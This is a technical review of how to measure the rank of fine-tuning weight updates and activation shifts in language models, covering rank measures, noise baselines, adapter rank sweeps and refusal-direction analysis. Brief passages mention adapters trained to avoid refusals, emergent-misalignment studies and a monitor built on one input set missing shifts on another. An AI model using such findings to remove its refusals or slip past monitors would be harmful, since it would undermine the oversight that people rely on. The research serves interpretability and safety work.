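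A shared mean this large is realistic. The four inputs in the example have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages of 0.86 to 0.99 between random activations, at the layers where the models' representations of different languages overlapped most. For a large set of vectors of equal length, an average cosine similarity of 0.86 means the direction of the mean accounts for at least about 86% of their total squared length.

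A large mean in the inputs aligns the shifts only if the update acts on that mean. If ΔW multiplied the second and third coordinates by 0.1 and the first by zero, the same four inputs would give shifts spread evenly over two directions. Training usually changes a matrix's output for the mean. The loss gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms δxᵀ, one per input, where δ is the gradient at the matrix's output. Since every x contains the mean m, the sum contains (Σδ)mᵀ, which vanishes only if the δ's sum to zero.

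*ZO-Act* (2026) provides some evidence from full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on a language-understanding task. The dominant input direction of the query matrices barely moved over three passes through the data, and that one direction accounted for a clear part of the gradient.

### Inputs that lie in a small subspace

Inputs can have a mean of zero and still lie close to one line. Changing the signs in the example gives the inputs (10, 0.5, 0.5), (10, −0.5, −0.5), (−10, 0.5, −0.5) and (−10, −0.5, 0.5). The shift matrix again has singular values 2, 0.1 and 0.1, and subtracting the mean shift doesn't change them because the mean is now zero.

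More generally, if the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace and the columns of V form a basis for it, then X = VC for some matrix C, and ΔW X = (ΔW V)C. Because ΔW V has only k columns, ΔW X has rank at most k. Whatever ΔW does outside the subspace has no effect on these inputs.

The size of the subspace depends heavily on the model and the text. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with a few very large activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these activations reached about 8,000. Models such as Llama-3-8B, whose activations grew gradually to 30 or 40, needed hundreds of components.

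Small samples can make activations seem to occupy fewer dimensions than they do. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) measured activations on 200 prompts and found effective ranks of 57 to 63 out of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. With 200 prompts, the Llama figure could not have exceeded 5% of the dimensions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) used 10 million activations from broad text and found an effective rank of around 90% of the dimensions in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. The two papers define effective rank differently, and the larger study excluded extreme activations, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a good reason to doubt that a few hundred similar prompts are enough to show everything an update can do.

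### Many updates that write to the same direction

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices. Suppose that the down-projections in all 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct receive rank-one updates with different read directions a₁, …, a₄₈ but the same write direction b. Their ranks add up to 48. But the residual stream sums what the layers write, so the updates together contribute

(a₁ · x₁) b + … + (a₄₈ · x₄₈) b = (a₁ · x₁ + … + a₄₈ · x₄₈) b,

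where xₖ is the input to the k-th matrix. This is a multiple of b for every text. As with several attention heads, updates with different write directions would also stay on one line if their strengths kept the same proportions in every text.

*Subspace Networks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole layers. If every layer writes to the same small subspace, everything the layers add to the residual stream stays in that subspace. A fine-tuned model does not meet this condition, because its original weights still write to other directions, and their outputs change when the updates shift their inputs.

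Training can align the updates across layers. The loss gradient flows back through the same residual-stream additions that carry activations forward, so neighbouring layers receive similar gradients. The layers in between alter these gradients, so the alignment has to be checked in each model.

### Later layers that suppress all but one component

A shift can also start out spread over many directions and become nearly one-dimensional as it passes through later layers. To first order, those layers multiply the shift by their Jacobian J. Suppose J is the same for every input and has singular values 1, 0.05 and 0.05. The zero-mean inputs in the table gave a shift matrix whose three singular values were all 0.1. Multiplying by J changes these to 0.1, 0.005 and 0.005, so one direction holds 99.5% of the squared size.

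Layers only add to the residual stream, so they can weaken a component only by writing something that cancels it or by making the rest of the stream so large that the component hardly matters after normalisation. Models seem to weaken disturbances this way. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the residual stream and found that the part of the shift along that vector decayed exponentially over the following layers. But if the layers weakened every component equally, the shift would shrink without losing rank.

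Later layers also appear to treat directions unequally. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early activations in six models and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect. When the effect was measured by the change in the model's predictions, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least. Directions that separated two versions of a concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a stronger effect than mixtures of two such directions. If an update pushes activations along one concept direction and many generic ones, its effect at the last layer might therefore be mostly along the concept direction.

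It is less clear that later layers reduce a shift to one direction on their own. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to its last layer over 1,000 prompts. The singular values fell rapidly, but the researchers still classed 1,536 of the 2,304 directions as "live", meaning that the later layers transmit them strongly. They caution that the other, "quiet" directions can still matter in some contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the largest singular values of four models' Jacobians fit power laws, which describe a gradual decline with no sharp drop after the largest value.

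### The same update on other inputs

The rank of a shift depends on the inputs as well as the update, so a shift that is low-rank on some inputs may not be on others. Nakamura compared three models with their aligned versions on harmful requests and harmless questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the squared size of the shift on the harmful requests, but it took about 24 on the harmless questions. The corresponding numbers were 17 and 34 in Gemma-2-9B, and 16 and 18 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Subtracting the mean shift raised the number for harmful requests to between 76 and 80.

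The same update can produce an equally concentrated shift in a different direction on other inputs. Applied to (±0.5, 10, ±0.5), the update 0.1·I again puts 99.5% of the shift's squared size in one direction, but that direction is perpendicular to the one for (10, ±0.5, ±0.5). A developer who tested each set separately would find a nearly one-dimensional shift both times, but a monitor built on one set's direction would miss nearly all of the shift on the other set.

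### The smallest update that produces a given change

The inputs can also limit the rank of the update itself, if the update is no larger than it needs to be. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, start from a required change in a network's outputs and work back to the smallest update of one matrix that produces it. Let D be the shift matrix that the updated matrix must produce for the later layers to give the new outputs. The update has to satisfy ΔW X = D. Among the solutions, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is

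ΔW* = D X†,

where X† is the pseudoinverse of X, which reverses X as far as possible. For a single input x and required shift d, this gives d xᵀ/‖x‖², a rank-one update that reads along x and writes along d.

The proof writes every solution as D X† + Q, where QX = 0. Q is a hidden part of the update, with no effect on the inputs in X. The two parts are perpendicular when treated as long vectors, so

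‖ΔW‖² = ‖D X†‖² + ‖Q‖²,

and the smallest solution has Q = 0. For example, suppose that the only requirement is to shift (10, 0, 0) by (1, 0, 0). The update 0.1·I does this, but the smallest update multiplies only the first coordinate by 0.1. The rest of 0.1·I is hidden on this input, though it would affect others.

Conversely, the rank inequality means that the smallest update, D X†, cannot have a higher rank than D or X. If only s inputs need new outputs, D has s nonzero columns, so the smallest update has rank at most s. If X has low rank, so does the smallest update, however many outputs must change. No exact solution can have a lower rank than D, so the smallest update also has the lowest possible rank.

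A low-rank update can still be large if it must shift some inputs and leave others unchanged. To shift (10, 0.5, 0.5) by a vector of length one, the smallest update needs a read direction of length 0.10. If (10, 0.5, −0.5) and (10, −0.5, 0.5) must stay where they are, the read direction has to be (0, 1, 1), which is 14 times as long. This direction is orthogonal to the inputs' shared mean, so the shift depends only on the small differences between them. If (10, −0.5, −0.5) must also stay where it is, no update can meet all the constraints, because this input is the sum of the other two fixed inputs minus the one that must move. The formula then gives a least-squares compromise.

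Evans and Tanner also state that the smallest update is approximately low-rank when the inputs are approximately low-rank. This holds only if the update is allowed some error in reproducing the shifts. For example, the four inputs (10, ±0.5, ±0.5) have 99.5% of their squared size in one direction, but the only update that shifts each input by exactly a tenth of itself is 0.1·I, whose singular values are all equal. A rank-one update that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 reproduces all but 0.5% of the shifts' squared size. Evans and Tanner cover such cases with a version of the theorem for targets restricted to the strongest input directions.

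The exact theorem applies to a change in one layer and assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that the required shift can be recovered from the new outputs. Evans and Tanner use a first-order approximation for language models, which do not strictly satisfy this assumption. There is no closed formula for changes in several layers, though allowing more layers to change can't increase the minimum total size of the change.

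### Why trained updates need not be the smallest

Ordinary training lowers a loss without minimising the size of the update. Evans and Tanner trained one layer at a time in a five-layer network to change the class of a single input, with a penalty on the size of the update. With a weak penalty, the updates were 1.3 to 3.9 times as large as the theoretical minimum, because greater confidence kept lowering the loss after the class had changed. With a penalty 100 times as strong, only updates to the last two layers changed the class, and these were within 7% of the minimum.

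The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which solution training reaches. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) analyses a linear problem with one input x and one target y. It uses SignGD, which changes every weight by the same amount at each step, as a simple stand-in for Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning. Starting from zero weights, SignGD converges to y sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x. An idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, converges to the smallest solution, y xᵀ/‖x‖².

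For x = (10, 0.5, 0.5) and a target of length one, the SignGD solution is 1.6 times as large as the smallest solution. Both fit x perfectly, but on the new input (0, 1, 0) the SignGD solution produces an output about 18 times as large. Both have rank one, so in this problem the optimiser changes the size of the update and its effect on other inputs, but not its rank.

On larger problems, the optimiser can also affect the rank. The Muon optimiser makes the singular values of each step nearly equal. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes this as writing a full-rank matrix in a single step, whereas AdamW, a common variant of Adam, builds one from many low-rank steps. The high rank of a trained update may come partly from the optimiser rather than the learned behaviour.

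The theory's prediction for small changes holds loosely in at least one trained model. *Behemoth* (2026) used full fine-tuning to make a single edit to a model trained on synthetic data. The effective rank of the weight changes was under 40 out of a maximum of 256, especially in the MLP layers. Training fewer blocks lowered the rank further, in some cases by a factor of 10, so even for one edit the rank depended on which weights were trained. *Behemoth* concludes that the rank found in full fine-tuning is not a helpful guide to the rank an adapter needs.

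Larger fine-tuning runs produce updates that are further from low-rank. Altaf found that these updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and are close to full rank if every direction above a low threshold is counted. The weak directions could have no visible effect on the inputs a researcher tests and still affect the model on others. Deleting them and testing the model on a wider range of inputs would show whether they matter.

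## Measuring the rank of the weight update

The measured rank of a trained update depends on how heavily the measure weights the update's many weak directions. For the same matrix, one common measure can give 97% of the maximum rank and another less than 10%. Either number is hard to interpret without the same measurement of a random matrix and of an update from unrelated training. The procedure is to confirm that the two checkpoints are related, subtract them, compute the singular values of the difference for each matrix, and make these two comparisons. Altaf followed all of these steps, and the results cast doubt on some common interpretations of high and low rank.

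### From two checkpoints to a weight update

The difference between two checkpoints is an update only if training turned one into the other. A quick check is the cosine similarity between their weights, treated as long vectors. Altaf measured at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and 0.20 to 0.60 for code and maths models that had gone through much more training. The instruction-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, scored 0.00 against the main released version of its base model, which started from different random weights. It scored 0.995 against a checkpoint on a separate branch. The stable rank (defined below) would not have revealed the mismatch, since it was 7.7% of the maximum for the unrelated pair and 8.0% for the real update.

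Rounding can also distort the difference. Most released models store their weights in bf16, a format with eight significant bits. If a training step is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, the weight doesn't change. In a first round of training with bf16 weights, Altaf found that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, so the reported runs use 32-bit weights.

Rounding in released models adds faint noise to the difference between their weights, which can raise the measured rank because the noise spreads over every direction. The preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 1B each changed the weights by less than 0.5%. In the preference-training update, 39% of the entries were exactly zero, and only 13% of the directions were stronger than simulated rounding errors. In the reinforcement-learning update, the figures were 52% and 3%. Most of the weak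 directions in such updates may come from rounding.

### Five measures of rank

Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of ΔW, and let pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼσⱼ² be the share of the matrix's total squared size, or *energy*, in direction i. Altaf compares five measures. The table shows each one for three sets of singular values.

| Measure | Definition | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (10, 1, 1, 1) | One 10 and a hundred 1s |
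|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values of at least 0.01 σ₁ | 4 | 4 | 101 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 81 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ | 4 | 2.2 | 89 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 4 | 1.06 | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 4 | 1.03 | 2 |

All five measures agree when the directions are equally strong. For singular values (10, 1, 1, 1), the squares are 100, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 103. The top direction holds 97% of the energy, so the energy rank is 1 and the stable rank is 103/100. The participation ratio is 103²/10,003, or about 1.06. The entropy effective rank is higher because it uses the singular values without squaring them, so the top direction's share is only 10/13. The threshold count is 4 because it counts every singular value above 0.1 equally.

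The last column is closer to a trained update. The hundred weak directions together hold as much energy as the strong one, and the measures range from 2 to 101. The threshold count is the number of directions the update affects at all, while the stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the total energy. Someone who reports "the effective rank" of this update without naming the measure could mean 2 or 101.

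None of the measures depends on the size of the update, so a researcher has to report the size separately, for example as the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by that of W.

### Comparing the update with noise

A random matrix provides a baseline. If an m by n matrix has independent Gaussian entries with variance one, its total energy is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. Its stable rank is therefore about

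mn/(√m + √n)².

A purely random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its maximum rank. The query matrices of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B are 896 by 896, so a purely random update to one of them would have a stable rank of about 224. A measured value of 200 would therefore not point to much structure.

Altaf trained all 168 attention and MLP matrices of this model on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, and measured the update to each. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives the average results as percentages of the maximum rank, and includes the pretrained weights and an update from training on text with scrambled word order.

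| Measure | Instruction update | Scrambled-text update | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 74.5% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 44.0% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 20.2% | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 4.2% | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The instruction update has almost the same threshold count as noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower, and its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. The threshold is arbitrary, and raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value moves the update's count from 2% below that of noise to 18% below.

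The average over 168 matrices hides differences between types of matrix. The stable rank of the update was about 29 for query matrices and 32 for value matrices. These are 3.2% and 25.1% of the maximum, because the value matrices in this model are only 128 by 896 and so have a much lower maximum rank. The percentages alone would make the query updates look much more concentrated than the value updates. It is safer to report each type of matrix separately, with its shape.

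The pattern also appeared in thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their threshold counts were 91% to 99% of the maximum, and their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

Being more concentrated than noise is a weak test, however. The pretrained weights are also far more concentrated than noise, and so was the difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints.

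### Comparing the update with unrelated training

To link a low rank to what a model learned, a researcher needs to compare the update with updates from training on something else. Altaf trained the same model on Wikipedia articles and on Python code, with the same number of tokens and optimiser settings. The stable ranks were 9.3% and 9.4%, nearly the same as the 9.7% for instructions. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank varied more with the data, but the figure for instructions (2.5%) fell between those for Wikipedia (2.0%) and code (3.4%).

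Scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates. Its documents contain the same words as the Wikipedia articles but little to learn beyond how common each word is. A single direction held 9% of the update's energy in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 21% in SmolLM2-360M. The cause is unknown. A general push towards common words doesn't seem to explain it, because the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also pushed the model that way.

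Preference training gave a similar result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. The study ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then ran a control with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the normally trained model favoured the right answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. Yet the two updates were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5%. Their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two normal DPO runs with different random seeds.

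These controls make it hard to argue that a concentrated update means the model learned something simple. Training that taught no preference produced nearly the same spectrum as training that did. The evidence is limited because it comes from one author, whose own training runs used models of 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters and about two million tokens per pass through the data. The preference experiment used only one model, and the scrambled-text run used only one seed per model. The released models support the comparison with noise at a larger scale, but they cannot replace the controls because their training differed in many ways.

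### What singular values leave out

Two updates can have identical singular values and opposite effects. Altaf replaced the directions of the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into its instruction-tuned version with random ones, but kept its singular values, which left all five rank measures unchanged. Adding this altered update to the base model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 59.5% to 5.8%. The instruction-tuned model scores 64.5% in its own chat format.

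Tests on the same model partly answer whether the weak directions matter. Keeping a number of directions equal to the entropy effective rank retained 83% of them and 98.9% of the energy. Deleting the rest had no measurable effect on the score for 300 of the maths problems (+0.5 percentage points, 95% interval −1.3 to +2.3). Keeping only a number equal to the stable rank removed 59% of the energy and lowered the score by 4.2 points. The stable rank is therefore a poor guide to how many directions to keep, although it describes the top of the spectrum well. These tests covered only maths problems, so the deleted directions could still affect other behaviour.

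### The rank of an adapter is a setting

A researcher can measure the rank that full fine-tuning produced, but the developer of a low-rank adapter chooses its maximum rank r before training starts. At r = 1, every nonzero update has rank 1 by all five measures, whatever the model has learned, so measuring the rank afterwards reveals nothing about the behaviour.

At higher settings, the adapter rank r only sets an upper limit on the rank of the update. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two RoBERTa models, both small language models, on three language-understanding tasks. They varied r from 1 to the full width of the layer. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than r and stayed within a narrow range. The update from a rank-32 adapter can therefore have most of its energy in far fewer than 32 directions.

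The noise baseline has to change as well, because a Gaussian matrix has full rank and every low-rank adapter looks concentrated beside it. A fairer baseline is the product of a random B and a random A with the same shapes as the adapter's matrices. When r is much smaller than the dimensions of W, the r singular values of this product are nearly equal, so its stable rank is close to r.

The direction a rank-one adapter learns need not represent the concept behind the behaviour, either. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained rank-one adapters on tasks such as translating, solving problems step by step and avoiding refusals. The adapters changed the models' behaviour effectively, but their directions were only slightly better than random ones at detecting the corresponding concepts in activations. On several tasks, steering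 worked even with a random direction in each layer, as long as the strength varied with the input.

### Counting write directions across matrices

A rank-one adapter gives each adapted matrix one write direction, so adapting all the attention and MLP matrices gives 168 write directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 252 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has seven of these matrices in each of its 48 layers, so it would have 336 write directions, more than ten times as many as a single rank-32 adapter. Hsu and colleagues adapted only the last MLP matrix in each layer, so their models had one write direction per layer.

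Only 96 of the 336 write directly to the residual stream, namely those of the attention output matrices and the MLP down-projections.

Some of the 96 may point the same way, so the count is an upper limit on the number of distinct directions. To find out how many are distinct, a researcher can scale each write direction to length one, place them side by side as the columns of a matrix, and compute its participation ratio. For N columns, this is

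N²/Σᵢⱼ cos²(bᵢ, bⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each vector with itself. If all 96 directions are the same, the result is 1. If they are random directions in 5,120 dimensions, it is about 94. A result near 94 would mean that the adapters share hardly any directions, despite the label "rank one".

This calculation gives weak and strong adapters equal weight. Scaling each column to length ‖a‖‖b‖, the adapter's only nonzero singular value, weights them by strength. The length of b alone does not measure strength, because doubling b and halving a changes the length of b but not the update.

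### Reading success in a rank sweep

In a rank sweep, a researcher trains the same model on the same data with adapters of different ranks and compares the scores. If rank one does as well as rank 64, then one write direction per adapted matrix is enough for that score. Sweeps on insecure code, which researchers have used to study emergent misalignment, can be read the same way. A sweep doesn't show that the models changed in the same way or that their scores would match on another test.

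In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks with adapters of rank 1 to 64 and with full fine-tuning. On five of the tasks, rank one came within about 1.1 percentage points of full fine-tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 86.8% at rank one, 87.2% at rank 64 and 87.5% with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning did more damage to the models' ability to predict their original training text, which the researchers call forgetting, and the task scores don't show this difference.

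Adapters and full fine-tuning also changed the weights differently. With adapters, the tuned matrix W + ΔW often had strong singular vectors unlike any singular vector of W. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the ten strongest singular vectors and mostly made small changes to existing ones. In LLaMA2-7B, a larger language model, intruder dimensions appeared with adapters of rank up to at least 256, but not with a rank-2048 adapter trained on maths.

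A rank-one update can create an intruder. Suppose v is a random direction and training adds λvvᵀ to W, with λ much larger than W's largest singular value. The strongest singular vector of the sum is then close to v, which is nearly perpendicular to every singular vector of W. An update with its energy spread over many weak directions is less likely to create an intruder.

Intruder dimensions mattered more for forgetting than for the task. In a rank-256 adapter for maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size, which reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by only 0.1%. So a direction can be among the strongest in the tuned weights and still contribute little to the skill being trained. The researchers also measured the effective rank of the updates, but it did not explain the differences in behaviour between adapters and full fine-tuning.

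A rank sweep can mislead if it also changes the scaling of the update, because an apparent effect of rank may then be an effect of scaling. Standard adapters multiply BA by α/r, where the developer chooses the constant α. If α stays at 8, the multiplier is 8 at rank 1 but 0.125 at rank 64. If α is 2r, the multiplier is always 2. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the two rules gave similar task accuracy, but with α fixed at 8 the higher-rank adapters had a much smaller effective rank, more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. Larger learning rates also produced more intruder dimensions.

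### Reading failure in a rank sweep

A rank-one adapter may fail because the behaviour needs more directions, or because training did not find a good one. The image-captioning experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the second explanation, because rank-one adapters scored much higher when training started from a better direction. They obtained this direction by averaging the difference between the model's activations for text and for images. On a test of answering questions about images, ordinary rank-one adapters scored 15.6% and rank-eight adapters 50.4%. Rank-one adapters reached 57.2% with the new starting direction, and 63.4% with another method that starts from the singular vectors of the pretrained weights.

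The size of the effect is less certain. Over five random seeds, ordinary rank-one adapters averaged 135.4 on image captioning, with a standard deviation of 7.1, and those with the better start averaged 140.6, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The 98.1 from the original comparison is not typical, because it is more than five standard deviations below the ordinary average, too far to be one of those five runs. The starting direction hardly mattered for Qwen2-VL-7B, a different vision-language model, where the scores were 143.7 and 144.1.

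The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues argue that a random write direction is almost perpendicular to the useful one. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 1/64, which would leave only a weak training signal. But a standard adapter starts with b at zero and only a is random. For such an adapter, the gradient for b is

Σ (a · x) δ,

where the sum runs over the inputs x, and δ is again the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The first training step therefore points b in a direction that depends on the data. A random a can still weight the inputs badly, but this is a different problem from the one in their theory. The experiments show that the start of training can matter, whatever the reason.

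A researcher should repeat the rank-one run with several seeds, learning rates and starting directions before concluding that a behaviour needs a higher rank. If all of these runs fail and a slightly higher rank succeeds reliably, it becomes more plausible that the rank-one runs failed because they had too few directions.

### Predicting the adapter rank from full fine-tuning

The rank of a full fine-tuning update can be a poor guide to the rank an adapter needs, so measuring it is not a reliable substitute for the sweep. In its fact-editing experiments, *Behemoth* measured rank as the number of directions that capture 95% of the weight change. With full fine-tuning, this number was much higher for ten edits than for one, even when all ten replaced the same old answer with the same new one. Yet a rank-32 adapter was enough for those ten edits, while ten different edits needed an adapter of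 at least rank 64.

The two ranks also responded differently to the number of layers trained. For the larger edits, training fewer layers lowered the rank of the full fine-tuning update. Adapters of rank 32, however, generally needed several layers to make an edit, while those of rank 64 or more did not. A developer who saw a low rank after full fine-tuning of a single layer might therefore choose a small adapter for that layer, and it could fail. Different weight changes could produce nearly the same edit, so full fine-tuning did not necessarily find the one with the lowest rank.

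The model had only 31 million parameters, and the experiments included no adapter below rank 32, so they don't show how well a rank-one adapter would have worked.

*Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment* takes a more favourable view of measurements from full fine-tuning. It estimates that the gradients there can have a dimensionality more than 100 times the rank of an adapter. The paper treats this mismatch as a cause of the adapters' lower performance, and proposes giving each layer's adapter a rank that matches its gradients. This could help on tasks where adapters fall short. But a low-rank solution may still exist when the gradients have high dimensionality. With the ten identical edits, for example, full fine-tuning used many more directions than the task required.

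## Measuring the activation shift and removing its main directions

The number of directions the activations move in depends on the inputs as well as the weight update, so a researcher can't get it from the update's singular values alone and has to run both models on the same text and build the shift matrix. The researcher chooses the inputs, layer and token position, formats the text identically for both models, and computes the singular values of the shifts before and after subtracting their mean. The researcher then repeats the measurement on harmless text and unrelated concepts, and finally ablates the main directions to see whether the behaviour depends on them. Nakamura took these steps with three pairs of base and aligned models and found between 1 and about 80 directions, depending on the choices made in the procedure.

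### Inputs, layer and token position

Testing a claim about refusal requires harmful requests, which the aligned model refuses, and a matched set of harmless questions for comparison. Nakamura used 200 of each. Prompts that resemble the training data are a poor choice for testing whether fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour in general, because a low rank may only reflect how similar the prompts are.

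Nakamura measured activations at the last token of the prompt, when both models had read the same text. If each model writes its own answer, the two texts soon differ, and the shifts mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of reading different words. To measure shifts during an answer without this problem, a researcher can give both models the same written answer. Leaving out the first token or analysing it separately is also safer, because its activation is often far larger than those of other tokens and can dominate the singular values.

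The number of directions needed can vary widely between layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Nakamura needed 5 directions to account for 95% of the squared size of the shifts at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24. The average over all layers was 16.

### The same format for both models

Developers train chat models on text in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base model has usually never seen this template, so the obvious comparison gives the template to the aligned model and plain text to the base model. The difference between their activations then has two parts:

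h_aligned(chat) − h_base(plain) = [h_aligned(chat) − h_base(chat)] + [h_base(chat) − h_base(plain)].

The first bracketed term is the activation shift when both models receive the same input format. The second is the effect of adding the template to the base model's input, which is unrelated to alignment. Nakamura found that unmatched templates inflated the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.2 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

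Even when the formats match, an unfamiliar template may produce unusual activations in the base model. Repeating the measurement with plain text for both models would show how much this matters. The problem mostly disappears when the starting model is already a chat model, as in many experiments on emergent misalignment, because both versions have been trained with the template.

### The spectrum with and without the mean

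A large shared shift can make the shift matrix look nearly one-dimensional, whether the shift comes from a shared input mean or a constant that fine-tuning added. Reporting the spectrum with and without the mean shows how much of the concentration comes from the shared shift. The table gives the average number of directions that held 95% of the squared size of Nakamura's shifts on harmful requests. The last three columns use matched formats.

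| Model | Unmatched formats | Matched formats | Mean harmless shift subtracted | Own mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 43 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 59 | 80 |

Removing the mean raises the count for Llama from 12 to 78, even though the underlying shifts are the same. Suppose the mean accounts for 85% of the total squared size. To reach 95% of the total, the other directions have to supply only two-thirds of the remaining 15%. Once the mean is gone, they have to supply 95% of it, which takes many more of the weak directions. The threshold matters just as much. When Nakamura lowered it from 95% to 80%, a single direction was enough in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma. Someone could therefore correctly describe the Llama shift as having 1, 12 or 78 dimensions.

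Subtracting the average shift on harmless questions removes what alignment does to all prompts and keeps what is specific to harmful ones. Nakamura compared the strongest direction of each matrix with the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. The refusal direction is the difference between the aligned model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. With matched formats alone, the cosine similarity was 0.34 in Llama, 0.39 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen. Subtracting the average harmless shift raised it to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

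This agreement is partly built into the calculation. The average column of the new matrix is

(aligned harmful mean − aligned harmless mean) − (base harmful mean − base harmless mean).

The first bracket is the refusal direction, and the second is the same contrast in the base model. A high cosine is therefore expected wherever alignment has greatly strengthened the contrast. This confirms that the subtraction works as intended, but it is not independent evidence that alignment shifts activations along a single direction.

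Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, separated the constant part of the shift in another way. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), then fitted the new activations as a linear function, Wh + b, of the old activations h. The vector b absorbs any constant shift, so they counted the directions in W − I. After supervised fine-tuning, they needed only one direction in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around the 20th layer and fell back to one at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. The strongest direction predicted refusals well in the later layers, while some weaker ones responded to features such as fictional framing and role-play.

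However, the rank of W − I can differ from the rank of the shift matrix, because the fitted map describes how the shift depends on the activation, while the shift matrix describes how far the tested activations moved. If fine-tuning multiplied every activation by 1.1, W − I would be 0.1·I, whose singular values are all equal. But if the activations shared a large mean, nearly all of the shift would still lie along one direction.

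### How sample size limits the measured rank

The number of inputs caps the rank of the shift matrix, and subtracting the mean lowers the cap by one. A small sample can also make the measured effective rank too low, even when it is well below the cap. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of this error for the participation ratio.

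The main idea needs only a short calculation. Take the shifts for P inputs, subtract the mean and scale each shift sᵢ to length one. As with write directions, their participation ratio is

P²/Σᵢⱼ (sᵢ · sⱼ)².

The sum includes P terms that compare a shift with itself, and each of these equals 1 whatever the true dimensionality. The other P(P − 1) terms average about 1/D, where D is the participation ratio that an unlimited number of inputs would give. So for large P,

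1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/D.

Chun and colleagues include a third term for experiments that record only some of a network's neurons. That term isn't needed when a researcher can read the whole residual stream. The formula gives the following values.

| True participation ratio | Measured with 50 inputs | With 200 inputs | With 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 95 |
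| 1,000 | 48 | 167 | 667 |

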